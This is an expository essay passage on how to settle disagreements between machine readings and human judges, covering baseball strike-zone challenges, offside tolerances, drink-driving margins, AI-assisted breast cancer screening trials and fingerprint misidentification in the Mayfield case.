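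If the umpire's call stood on doubtful pitches, those calls would keep all of these biases. MLB's challenge system removes them only from challenged calls. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that umpires' calls still varied with the count in 2026, although differences related to a player's status had narrowed.

Speed is not a strong argument for ruling without a margin, because a computer could apply one just as quickly. NBC Sports' *MLB's new ABS challenge system explained* (2025) gives an average of 13.8 seconds per challenge in that year's spring training. A margin would slow the game only if a doubtful reading went to another official or led to a replay.

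### The case against

Critics usually complain that a final ruling looks certain. NBC Sports reports that MLB had acknowledged a margin of error but, when *The Athletic* looked into it, had not told players how large it was. This is a fair criticism of how the league presented the system, but not of the rule itself, because MLB could keep following the reading and also publish how often it expects close readings to be wrong.

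When a millimetre can decide a call, the rule also needs a very precise definition. The Korean league's published rules don't say whether a pitch that only partly overlaps the zone is a strike, so Cho and Lee inferred the answer by comparing possible definitions with the machine's calls. Counting any contact with the zone as a strike matched 98.6% of the calls, while requiring the whole ball to be inside matched 93.0%.

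Players sometimes dispute a reading even when it is final. At the Madrid Open in 2025, played on clay with electronic line calling, the system called a ball in, and Alexander Zverev photographed a mark that seemed to show it was out. The umpire could not overrule the system, and gave Zverev a warning for taking the photograph. Marks on clay can mislead, but they are evidence that doesn't come from the cameras, so they would be worth recording after a match even if officials won't stop play to consider them. If the marks on one line repeatedly differed from the system's calls in the same direction, someone should check the cameras.

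The most serious problem is using the same readings to judge the umpire. Umpire Scorecards used to count a call as a mistake only if it was almost certainly wrong, which was a guard band in the umpire's favour. It dropped this tolerance in 2026 because MLB's system doesn't seem to have one, and estimates that the change adds about 1.5 recorded mistakes per 100 pitches.

If a pitch reads 0.1 inch outside the zone and the umpire called it a strike, there is roughly a one in four chance that the umpire was right. The pitch has to be ruled a ball or a strike, so it makes sense to follow the reading. But the site doesn't have to decide whether the umpire made a mistake, and could leave such pitches out of the umpire's record.

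### Offside

Football uses elements of both approaches. An attacker in the opponents' half is in an offside position if, when a teammate plays the ball, any part of the attacker's head, body or feet is nearer the goal line than both the ball and the second-last defender. Measuring this requires the positions of two moving players and the exact time of the kick.

Errors in timing the kick can matter more than errors in locating the players. A camera that records 50 frames a second leaves 20 milliseconds between frames. If an attacker sprints towards goal at 8 metres per second and a defender moves the other way at 2 metres per second, their relative position changes by 20 cm from one frame to the next. Even in the frame closest to the kick, their relative position can be off by up to 10 cm, however carefully an official draws the lines.

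At the 2022 World Cup, FIFA, football's world governing body, put a sensor in the ball that took 500 readings a second. In the same example, that rate cuts the largest position error caused by timing to 1 cm. Cameras also tracked 29 points on each player's body, though the software had to estimate where a boot or a shoulder ended. Video officials checked the result before the referee announced it, and the referee still had to judge whether a player in an offside position had interfered with play.

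England's Premier League introduced semi-automated offside technology in April 2025 and kept a tolerance of 5 cm in the attacker's favour. This tolerance is a guard band, but how much it protects against error depends on the players' relative speed. With the sprinting attacker and the 50-frame camera, if timing is the only source of error and the kick was equally likely to come at any point between frames, an attacker who measures 5 cm offside has only a 75% chance of having been offside. If the players' relative speed is 2.5 metres per second instead of 10, the timing error can't exceed 2.5 cm, and the tolerance covers it completely.

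Since both teams attack, the tolerance doesn't favour either of them overall. The league needs some other reason for it, such as wanting more goals or thinking it worse to disallow a good goal than to allow a bad one. If disallowing a good goal is twice as bad, the officials should be at least two-thirds sure before they rule a player offside. With a standard uncertainty of 5 cm and errors that follow a bell curve, the tolerance would need to be only about 2 cm.

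### One reading under three rules

If 1,000 drivers' samples all read 84, the limit is 80 and the standard uncertainty is 2, about 977 of the drivers are over the limit and 23 are not. The table shows what happens to them under each rule, assuming the arresting officers' opinions are independent of the reading and right 75% of the time.

| Rule | Over the limit and charged | Over the limit but not charged | Not over the limit but charged | Wrong results |
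|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's opinion decides | 733 | 244 | 6 | 250 |
| The laboratory deducts 6 mg | 0 | 977 | 0 | 977 |
| The reading decides, with no margin | 977 | 0 | 23 | 23 |

With no margin, the error harms the 23 innocent drivers. With the deduction, it harms other road users, because 977 drivers who were over the limit go free. If the officer's opinion decides, it harms some people in both groups, and the outcome for a driver depends partly on which officer made the stop.

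Following the reading produces by far the fewest mistakes, and it remains the best of the three options until a wrongful conviction is about 14 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Between about 14 and 130 times, the officer's opinion does best, and above that the deduction does. The officer's opinion does best in that range only because the example assumes that officers are independent and fairly accurate. If they suspect every driver they test, their opinion adds nothing and the result is the same as having no margin.

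The deduction works much better for readings closer to the limit. Of 1,000 drivers with a reading of 81, about 309 would not be over the limit. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as failing to charge a driver who is over the limit, charging all 1,000 would do far more harm than charging none.

In tennis, calling an out ball in is about as bad as calling an in ball out. If the system measures 1,000 balls at two standard uncertainties inside the line, calling them all in gives about 23 wrong calls. Over enough matches, these should benefit all players about equally.

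## When a reader and a machine disagree about a scan

In tennis and drink-driving cases, a fixed rule turns a machine's reading into a result. Breast screening programmes usually ask another person to decide when a reader and the software disagree. They already did this when two radiologists disagreed, and most studies of artificial intelligence (AI) in screening have added the software to that process.

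### Two readers and an arbitrator

A screening mammogram normally consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast. In many European countries two trained readers examine them, and each decides whether to recall the woman, which means inviting her back for tests such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. If the readers disagree, a third reader or a small group makes the final decision. This step is called arbitration. In Germany it takes the form of a "consensus conference" between the two readers and a head radiologist. In the United States a single radiologist usually reads each scan, according to AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*

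A second reading substantially improves cancer detection. Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, analysed about 258,000 Danish mammograms. The first reader alone found 63.7% of the cancers diagnosed within two years, while double reading with arbitration found 73.9%. Both correctly passed almost the same share of healthy women as normal (97.8% and 97.9%).

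Arbitration reduces false recalls. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, had pairs of readers arbitrate past cases from two London centres. If a "recall" from either original reader had been enough, the centres would have recalled 8.7% of the women without cancer. Arbitration cut this to 3.5%, but it also dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers that screening had originally found.

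### Where the machine can join in

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies that used AI at several points in the screening process. The table adapts the review's categories and adds the alert that appears after a reader has called a scan normal.

| What the machine does | Who decides if it disagrees with a reader | Does this test a review of a first call? |
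|---|---|---|
| Sorts scans before anyone reads them | The readers, for any scan they see. If the machine clears a scan alone, nobody is there to disagree | No, because there is no first call yet |
| Marks suspicious areas while a reader looks | The reader | No, because the reader sees the marks before deciding |
| Replaces the second reader | Usually an arbitrator | Partly. The first reader decides without the machine, but the machine also replaces a person |
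| Raises an alert after a "normal" call | The same reader, or a panel | Yes |

Nearly all of these are inform arrangements. In Sossavi and colleagues' review, only simulations let the machine recall a woman without a radiologist's agreement.

Simulations are a poor guide to how arbitration would work. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, combined the first reader's original opinion with the software's. When the two disagreed, they used the original arbitration decision or, if there was none, the second reader's opinion. So if both readers had passed a scan and the software flagged it, the simulation always kept the original pass. This method can estimate how much work the software would save, but it can't show whether a real arbitrator would have found a cancer on the flagged scan.

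### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence that AI can improve screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its full results. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more.

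Sossavi and colleagues report that radiologists recalled women in the top 1% of risk unless they saw an obvious false positive. This is the closest the trial came to letting the machine override a radiologist.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference was not statistically significant, but the trial narrowly met its aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

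The higher sensitivity doesn't mean that AI prevented one late diagnosis for every extra cancer it detected. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a review of the field, gives MASAI's detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 in the control group. Those rates imply that screening detected about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Even a 35% reduction in interval cancers would have meant only about 33 fewer. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening or never caused symptoms.

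An expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), argues that the extra detections were a real benefit because most were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging because screening is meant to catch such cancers early, but a cancer that grows too slowly to cause harm could also fit that description.

MASAI compared two complete ways of running a screening programme. It can't show when a machine should overturn a radiologist, because the software had already sorted the scans, and marked some of them, before any radiologist made a call.

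### Alerts after a "normal" call

The German PRAIM study provides more direct evidence. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 462,000 women at 12 sites. For each scan, radiologists could choose between their usual software and a viewer with AI. The AI viewer tagged more than half of the scans as "normal" before anyone opened them. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist called one of these scans normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area outlined, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

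At least one radiologist used the AI viewer for 260,739 of the women. The alert appeared on 2,233 of their scans, and radiologists accepted it 1,077 times. After further review, 541 of these women were recalled and 204 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, but a second radiologist also read every scan and might have caught some of them.

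The first calls were not completely independent of the machine either. A scan that could trigger the alert never had a "normal" tag, so a radiologist who noticed the missing tag had a small hint about the machine's reading.

Across the whole study, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rates were 37.4 and 38.3. These figures depend on a statistical correction, because the women were not randomly assigned. Some radiologists read the "normal" scans in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones. Before the correction, the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4 without.

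GEMINI, a Scottish evaluation, separated the readers' first decision from the AI output more cleanly. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,889 women in one region. Two readers, and a third if they disagreed, decided whether to recall each woman without seeing any AI output. If they decided not to recall a woman but the software would have, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious areas outlined.

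The software flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had cleared. The senior readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 from routine screening. Human arbitrators had already cleared four of the 11 women before the software flagged them.

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested software as a third reader with 15,356 women in Germany. The software sent its highest-scoring scans to the consensus conference even if both radiologists had cleared them. This increased scans discussed from 1,403 to 2,264, recalls from 689 to 838, and cancers found from 105 to 115.

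| Study | Extra reviews prompted by the machine | Women recalled | Cancers found | Share of these recalls with cancer | Share in ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisemann and colleagues | 2,233 | 541 | 204 | 38% | 15% |
| de Vries and colleagues | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 20% | 22% |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 | 10 | 7% | 15% |

In PRAIM, one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one flag in 122 in GEMINI and one in 86 in Lehnen and colleagues' study. The threshold probably explains much of the difference. PRAIM's safety net covered only 1.5% of scans, while the GEMINI software marked nearly 15% for recall. PRAIM's alert also reached individual radiologists before a colleague's opinion could correct their mistakes, so there were more missed cancers to find.

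### What arbitrators do with the machine's flags

In the London study, Warren and colleagues tested AI as a replacement for the second reader. They took mammograms from about 45,600 women whose later health they knew, and combined the first reader's original decision with the software's. Unlike in the simulations, people then settled the disagreements. Working in pairs, 22 readers carried out 8,732 arbitrations, some with the AI's opinion and some with a second human reader's.

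After arbitration, the AI version found 49.2% of cancers and the human version 48.0%. These figures look low because they include cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later, many of which were probably hard or impossible to see at the time. Specificity was 96.8% for the AI version and 96.5% for the human version. Using AI would have cut total reading time by about 40%, even though arbitrations rose by 53%.

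Most of the machine's apparent advantage in finding cancers early disappeared in arbitration, when people reviewed its flags. Before arbitration, either the first reader or the software had flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%.

The arbitrators had a difficult job because the software flagged 3,124 cases in which the woman didn't have cancer. They rightly dismissed 2,307 of these, but they also dismissed 93 flags on women who did have cancer or whose cancer appeared later. Original screening had found 13 of those 93 cancers, another 28 were interval cancers, and the next screening round found the other 52.

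The arbitrators were not wrong in all 93 cases. Expert readers had recorded where the cancer was in 84 of the women. In 36 of them, the software outlined the wrong place. An arbitrator who dismisses an outline around healthy tissue has judged that outline correctly, even if there is cancer elsewhere in the breast. In another 24 women the software outlined only the cancer, and in 20 it outlined the cancer along with other areas. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the software found one of them.

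Even a correctly placed flag might not have led to an earlier diagnosis, because follow-up tests could have found nothing at that stage. But the 44 cases with a correct outline and a single recorded cancer give a reasonable estimate of how many opportunities for earlier diagnosis were lost in arbitration.

The software calculated a score for each outlined area but didn't show it to the arbitrators, so areas with high and low scores looked the same. The arbitrators therefore lacked the information that made combining people and software work in Kerrigan and colleagues' photograph experiment. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value and the suspected type of abnormality for each area. They also suggest telling readers later which flagged areas turned out to be cancer.

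If arbitrators are too hard on the machine, acting on its flags only when they look worse than a radiologist's, cancer should be more common among the women they recall on its flags than among those they recall on a radiologist's. A Swedish study found this pattern. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* quotes the study's lead author, Karin Dembrower, as writing that the consensus discussion recalled a smaller proportion of women flagged by AI than of those flagged by a radiologist, but that the cancer yield among those recalled was "several times higher" for the AI flags.

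PRAIM's figures point the same way, GEMINI's show little difference, and those from Lehnen and colleagues suggest the panel may have been too willing to accept the machine's flags. The comparison is rough because a few obvious cancers can raise the average even when arbitrators treat borderline cases fairly. Still, a programme could calculate these shares from its own records and ask arbitrators to reconsider their standard if the gap is large.

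### An example with 10,000 women

Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer. A reader finds 45 of the cancers and also recalls 300 healthy women. The machine then checks the scans the reader passed. It flags 10 of the 15 missed cancers and 500 more healthy women.

If every flag leads to a recall, the programme finds 55 cancers and recalls 800 healthy women. If an arbitrator instead reviews each flag and accepts 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, that adds 6 detected cancers and 50 false recalls, for totals of 51 and 350.

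| Rule | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled | Extra false recalls per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader decides alone | 45 | 300 | |
| The machine's flags lead to automatic recall | 55 | 800 | 50 |
| An arbitrator reviews the flags | 51 | 350 | 8 |

The arbitrator's decision is another piece of evidence in Bayes' rule. After a flag alone, the odds that the woman has cancer are 10 to 500, a probability of about 2%. The arbitrator accepts 60% of flags when the woman has cancer and 10% when she doesn't, so an acceptance multiplies the odds by six and raises the probability to about 11%. A rejection lowers it from 2% to just under 1%.

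Automatic recall still finds four cancers that arbitration misses, but it also produces 450 more false recalls, or about 112 for each extra cancer found. So it is the better rule only if missing a cancer is at least 112 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. That is a plausible value to put on finding an aggressive cancer early. But if half of the extra cancers would never have caused harm, the ratio rises to about 225. The programme would also need appointments for 855 women instead of 401.

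The result depends on how well the arbitrator can tell true flags from false ones. The London arbitrators accepted 26% of the machine's false flags, although a human reader had also flagged some of those women. At that rate, arbitration in the example would produce 430 false recalls instead of 350. An arbitrator who accepted the same share of true and false flags would add work but do no better than picking flags at random.

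### Why screening rarely uses a plain override

One reason is that when a radiologist rejects an alert, it may take two or three years to learn whether a cancer was there. A tennis authority can compare a tracking system with a high-speed camera on the same day. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts that PRAIM's radiologists rejected were correct. A recall leads to tests that show within weeks whether there is cancer, so programmes learn about false alarms much sooner than missed cancers.

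Finding a cancer doesn't always help the woman. Some cancers would never have caused symptoms, and treating them does only harm. Doctors call this overdiagnosis and usually can't tell which patients it affects. In PRAIM, the AI group had one more detected cancer per 1,000 women, and 0.6 of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, only some of which would have become invasive. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, all nine invasive cancers that only the software found were of a type that tends to grow slowly. A machine can therefore correctly detect a cancer even when finding it now wouldn't make the woman better off.

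Readers may also have information that the machine does not. The GEMINI software did not use earlier images, and the senior readers dismissed 54% of the rejected flags because the area had not changed since an earlier mammogram. They dismissed others because they recognised a surgical scar or because doctors had already investigated the same spot.

That argument will weaken as software improves, and the PRAIM system already used earlier images when they were available. Earlier images can also mislead people. In the London study, among the women whose correct flags the arbitrators dismissed, 75% had earlier images, compared with about half of all women who went to arbitration with AI. Some of those cancers may have grown too slowly for the readers to notice a change.

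None of this rules out automatic recall for a small number of very suspicious scans. If GEMINI had recalled every woman the software flagged, recalls would have risen from about 490 to more than 1,800. With PRAIM's stricter threshold, recalling every woman with an alert would have added at most about 1,700 women, or 15%, to the 11,603 whom the AI group's radiologists recalled. At least one in 11 of the women with alerts had cancer. Warren and colleagues also mention sending high-confidence cases straight to recall. Automatic recall would be reasonable to test once follow-up shows how many of the rejected alerts were cancers.

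A programme can also settle a disagreement by getting more evidence instead of choosing between the reader and the machine. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on a trial of women whose mammograms looked normal but whom AI rated as high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. MRI is too expensive to use on everyone, but disagreement between the reader and the machine is a sensible way to choose who gets it.

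### Letting the machine clear scans alone

The opposite proposal is to let the machine pass low-risk scans without any radiologist seeing them. Supporters point out that nearly all screening scans are normal and that there are too few people to read them. Warren and colleagues put the UK's shortage of radiologists at 30%. The machine would make the only call on the scans it passes, so there would be no human call to overturn.

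The best direct evidence comes from a trial in Córdoba, Spain, by Elías-Cabot and colleagues. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* explains that the software labelled low-risk scans as normal and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, the trial included 31,301 women and applied standard double reading to the same scans in parallel, so a cancer that the software wrongly cleared could still be found. The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by nearly as much, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

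The trial cleared low-risk scans without a radiologist reading them and gave radiologists AI support on the rest. Clearing scans can't find cancers, so the extra detections must have come from the AI support, which a programme could use without clearing any scans. The trial does show that the losses from clearing low-risk scans were smaller than the gains from AI support on the others.

PRAIM gives an idea of what radiologists contribute by reading low-risk scans. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 scans as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women with these scans and found 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about seven in the whole group. If two radiologists each spent the average 39 seconds on each scan, the reading took roughly 170 hours per cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that, compared with ordinary double reading, automatically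 clearing all the "normal" scans would have reduced recalls by 15% and increased the number of cancers found by 16.7%.

That calculation may underestimate the losses. In the group without AI support, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software rated as normal, or one in about 4,300. In the AI group, they found one in about 7,700. The difference could be due to chance or to which scans radiologists chose to read in each viewer. But radiologists who saw a "normal" tag could also have looked less carefully, a form of automation bias. If so, the scans rated as normal in the AI group contained more cancers than radiologists found.

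The type of cancer also matters. Lehnen and colleagues' software gave four of the 115 detected cancers a score of 7 or less out of 10, and human readers caught all four. Three were triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the three receptors targeted by several common treatments. A rule that cleared every scan scoring 7 or less would have missed all four. Four is a small number, but a delay is likely to do more harm with triple-negative cancers than with the slow-growing ones that only the software found.

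Using the machine to cancel recalls that readers have already decided on looks harder to justify. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* (2021) tested this on past cases. The software would have prevented 30% of false recalls, but it would also have dismissed 17 of the 295 malignant abnormalities that readers had correctly recalled. Readers had already seen something suspicious in the recalled women's scans, so these women were far more likely to have cancer than women with low-risk scans that nobody had flagged.

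Better measures of uncertainty could make clearing scans safer. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a system that estimates the uncertainty of its reading of each scan. Given one scan with cancer and one without, it scored the one with cancer higher 96% of the time when uncertainty was low and 87% when it was high. Letting the machine decide only when uncertainty is low creates a margin of uncertain scans, all of which people read.

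A more cautious option is to use one reader instead of two for low-risk scans. Greater Copenhagen's programme has used AI to choose between single and double reading since November 2021, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. In GEMINI's simulations, the machine served as the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a scan was normal. This cut the workload by up to 37% without losing any of the cancers that routine screening had found. The Córdoba trial saved considerably more work by leaving low-risk scans unread. Whether the extra saving is worthwhile depends on what else the radiologists would do with the time. In a region where women wait months for a reading, letting the machine clear the lowest-risk scans could well prevent more late diagnoses than it causes. Where there are enough radiologists,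 keeping one reader takes under a minute per scan and gives a second chance to notice an aggressive cancer.

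## Who looks first, and how the result is stated, in forensic comparison

In the Scottish screening evaluation, readers decided whether to recall a woman before they saw the software's opinion. Fingerprint examiners often see the computer's results before they decide. The computer searches a database for prints that resemble a mark from a crime scene, and an examiner then decides whether any of them came from the same finger.

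### A near match from a database

On March 11, 2004, bombs exploded on commuter trains in Madrid. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag in a van and sent an image of it to the FBI. An examiner there marked seven features of the print, such as points where a ridge ended or forked, and searched for matches by computer. One search returned 20 candidates, and the examiner thought the print matched the fourth, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

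A second examiner verified the match, and the unit's head reviewed it and agreed. According to the US Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the FBI identified Mayfield on March 19 and arrested him on May 6, although Spanish police had reported in April that the prints didn't match. A fingerprint expert chosen by Mayfield's own lawyers also agreed with the FBI. On May 19 the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield was released the next day.

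The search software correctly found the most similar prints among those of more than 47 million people. But in a database that large, the most similar print can easily belong to the wrong person. Suppose that one finger in every 100 million resembles the mark as closely as Mayfield's did. If detectives find an innocent suspect by other means, the chance that one of that person's ten fingers looks this similar is 1 in 10 million. A search of 470 million fingers would turn up four or five innocent lookalikes on average. Nobody knows the real frequency, but the same resemblance is much less convincing when a database search produced the suspect and nothing else connects that person to the crime.

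The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* cites a Postal Inspection Service examiner who had spent 14 years helping investigate complaints about certified examiners. He recalled 25 to 30 false identifications, all but one involving candidates from computer searches. He didn't say what share of correct identifications also came from searches.

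The examiner's next mistake was to let Mayfield's print change how he read the mark. After seeing the print, he changed the type or position of five of the seven features he had originally marked. Four of those five had been right the first time. Ten features were similar in the mark, Mayfield's finger and Daoud's finger, but the examiner also counted five that had no counterpart on Daoud's finger, for a total of 15.

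The investigators called this circular reasoning. The examiner saw the extra five features only because he already believed in the match, yet they looked like further evidence for it. He and the unit chief also relied on tiny details such as pores, none of which corresponded to anything in Daoud's prints. Where the details differed, the examiners apparently attributed the differences to distortion.

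### How the list and the case affect the examiner

When a search finds the right person, that person is usually at the top of the candidate list. Examiners can learn this pattern and may then look less carefully at candidates further down.

Researchers tested whether a print's position on a candidate list affects examiners' decisions by slipping 3,680 lists into the ordinary casework of 23 fingerprint examiners. Each list had 15 candidates, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. The researchers varied the position of the matching print and left it out of some lists. Examiners were more likely to make false identifications among candidates near the top, even when the correct print was further down the list. The position of the correct print also affected how often they wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive.

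This is stronger evidence than a laboratory exercise would provide, because the examiners thought they were doing real work. It also suggests an easy remedy. The software could shuffle the candidates and hide their scores, so that the examiner judges each print on its own features. Someone could then combine the examiner's judgment with the computer's score without counting the score twice. But examiners would have to look at more candidates before reaching the right one.

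Information about the case can affect examiners too. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* describes a study in which the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror showed five examiners pairs of prints that they had matched about five years earlier. Each examiner was told that the pair was the one from the Mayfield error. Three now said that the prints didn't match, one said there was too little information to decide, and only one gave the same answer as before.

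Some of the five examiners might have changed their minds anyway. When other researchers showed examiners the same pairs twice, several months apart, the examiners repeated about 90% of their identifications. At that rate, the chance of at least four changes among five examiners is about 1 in 2,000, so the story about Mayfield almost certainly made a difference. But it was an unusually strong hint, and we can't tell from five people how often milder hints affect ordinary cases.

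A colleague's opinion can also influence an examiner before any comparison begins. *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability* tested how examiners decide whether a mark is clear enough to use. Examiners who knew that someone else had called a mark unsuitable were more likely to call it unsuitable themselves, but an earlier "suitable" call had no such effect. The influence was weaker among certified examiners. A laboratory that worries only about false matches could therefore overlook useful marks that examiners reject because a colleague did.

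### Recording, revealing and verifying in a fixed order

Most of the remedies control what an examiner knows at each stage. Dror and other researchers call the general approach linear sequential unmasking. For a mark that goes through a database search, a careful version would work like this:

1. A case manager removes information that the examiner doesn't need, such as a confession or the suspect's criminal record.
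2. The examiner studies the mark alone, records its features and how clear each one is, and decides whether it is usable.
3. The computer searches the database, and the examiner sees the candidates in random order without their scores.
4. The examiner compares the prints. If a candidate leads the examiner to reinterpret a feature, the examiner keeps the original entry and records the change and the reason.
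5. A second examiner goes through the same steps without knowing the first examiner's conclusion.
6. If the two disagree, the laboratory records both opinions before anyone tries to settle the matter.

The fourth step would have exposed the problem in the Mayfield case, because a supervisor would have seen five changes to seven features, each making the mark look more like Mayfield's print. The FBI had no rule against such changes and didn't require its examiners to document their first reading. The investigators could reconstruct part of that reading only because the computer search had stored the seven features.

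Examiners should still be able to revise their reading of a mark after seeing the suspect's print. A clean print can help them see a real feature in a smudged mark, and banning all revisions would lose that information. But a feature they noticed only after seeing the suspect's print should count for less than one they recorded beforehand.

Blind verification, the fifth step, is hard to arrange because a second examiner who is sent only identifications can guess what the first examiner decided. The laboratory has to send exclusions and inconclusive results as well, which takes more time. A laboratory that doesn't have time to do this for every case could start with cases where the mark is unclear and those where the suspect was found through a database search.

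Experts disagreed about whether blind verification would have prevented Mayfield's misidentification. Members of an international panel convened by the FBI thought that knowing the first examiner's verdict had "tainted" the later checks. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude this, partly because Kenneth Moses, the court-appointed expert, had made the same mistake without any pressure from FBI colleagues.

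That argument is weaker than it looks because Moses, though he didn't work for the FBI, knew what its examiners had concluded. He later recalled that when he saw eight matching features, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". The head of the FBI unit also admitted that his respect for the first two examiners had biased his own review.

The unit's record also suggests that its checks were not catching much. The unit chief said that he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since taking the job in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. Cautious first examiners could explain some of this, and colleagues may have resolved doubts informally, but examiners who work independently do disagree.

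Blind verification still can't rule out errors caused by a true resemblance. Ten features on Mayfield's finger were similar to Daoud's, and a second examiner who knew nothing about the case might have been fooled by them too. A very close lookalike makes both examiners more likely to be wrong even when they work separately, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a match.

After the error, the FBI reviewed earlier identifications from searches with digital prints. According to the watchdog's *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the laboratory also began reviewing fingerprint identifications in the cases of prisoners scheduled for execution.

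### How often examiners are wrong

The best-known test of fingerprint examiners, published in 2011, found false identifications in about 0.1% of comparisons between different people's prints. In 2025 Austin Hicklin and other researchers published a test closer to the Mayfield problem, because it used candidates from searches of the FBI's current database. In that test, 156 examiners gave 14,224 answers. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio in favour of the same finger, calculated from the percentages.

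| Examiner's answer | Prints from the same finger | Prints from different fingers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% | About 300 |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% | 1.4 |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% | About 1/17 |
| Mark not usable | 15.8% | 17.2% | 0.9 |

An identification is therefore strong evidence but not proof. If only a database search connects someone to a crime, and the odds that this person left the mark are 1 to 100 before the examiner's answer, an identification raises the probability to about 75%. If other evidence had already made the odds even, the probability after an identification would be 99.7%.

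One examiner made most of the false identifications, so the average error rate is too high for most examiners and much too low for that one. Ideally, a court would hear the tested accuracy of the examiner giving evidence as well as the profession's. The examiners also knew they were being tested, which may have made them more careful than usual, or more willing to say "inconclusive" because no detective was waiting for an answer.

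The inconclusive answers have caused a long dispute about the error rate. The table below shows the same results scored in three ways, leaving out marks that examiners called unusable.

| How inconclusive answers count | Error rate, different fingers | Error rate, same finger |
|---|---|---|
| As correct | 0.2% | 5% |
| Not at all | 0.3% | 6% |
| As errors | 16% | 26% |

Dror and the psychologist Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that counting every inconclusive answer as correct, or leaving them all out, makes examiners look better than they are. An examiner could get a perfect score by deciding only the easiest cases. They also thought an inconclusive answer can be a mistake when the prints contain enough information for a competent person to decide. Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler replied that an examiner who says "inconclusive" makes no claim about whose finger it was, so the answer can't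 be false in the way an identification can.

An inconclusive answer on a clear print is poor work, and a laboratory should want to know about it. But counting such answers with the false identifications gives an error rate of 16%, which would badly mislead a jury because nearly all of those "errors" did not link anyone to the print. The likelihood ratios avoid this problem because they are calculated from how often each answer was given, so nobody has to decide which answers were mistakes.

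They also show how lawyers could misuse an inconclusive result. A prosecutor might tell the jury that the examiner "could not exclude" the defendant, which sounds incriminating, while a defence lawyer might say that the examiner found no match. With a likelihood ratio of 1.4, the result is almost worthless to either side.

The "unable to identify or exclude" category is still valuable to investigators. In 2004, FBI examiners who could neither identify nor exclude a suspect usually reported that the mark was of "no value", so detectives could not tell that there was a possible suspect. The Inspector General's investigators worried that in a terrorism case, this practice could push an examiner towards an identification for fear of letting a bomber go. An explicit category gives the examiner a safer alternative.

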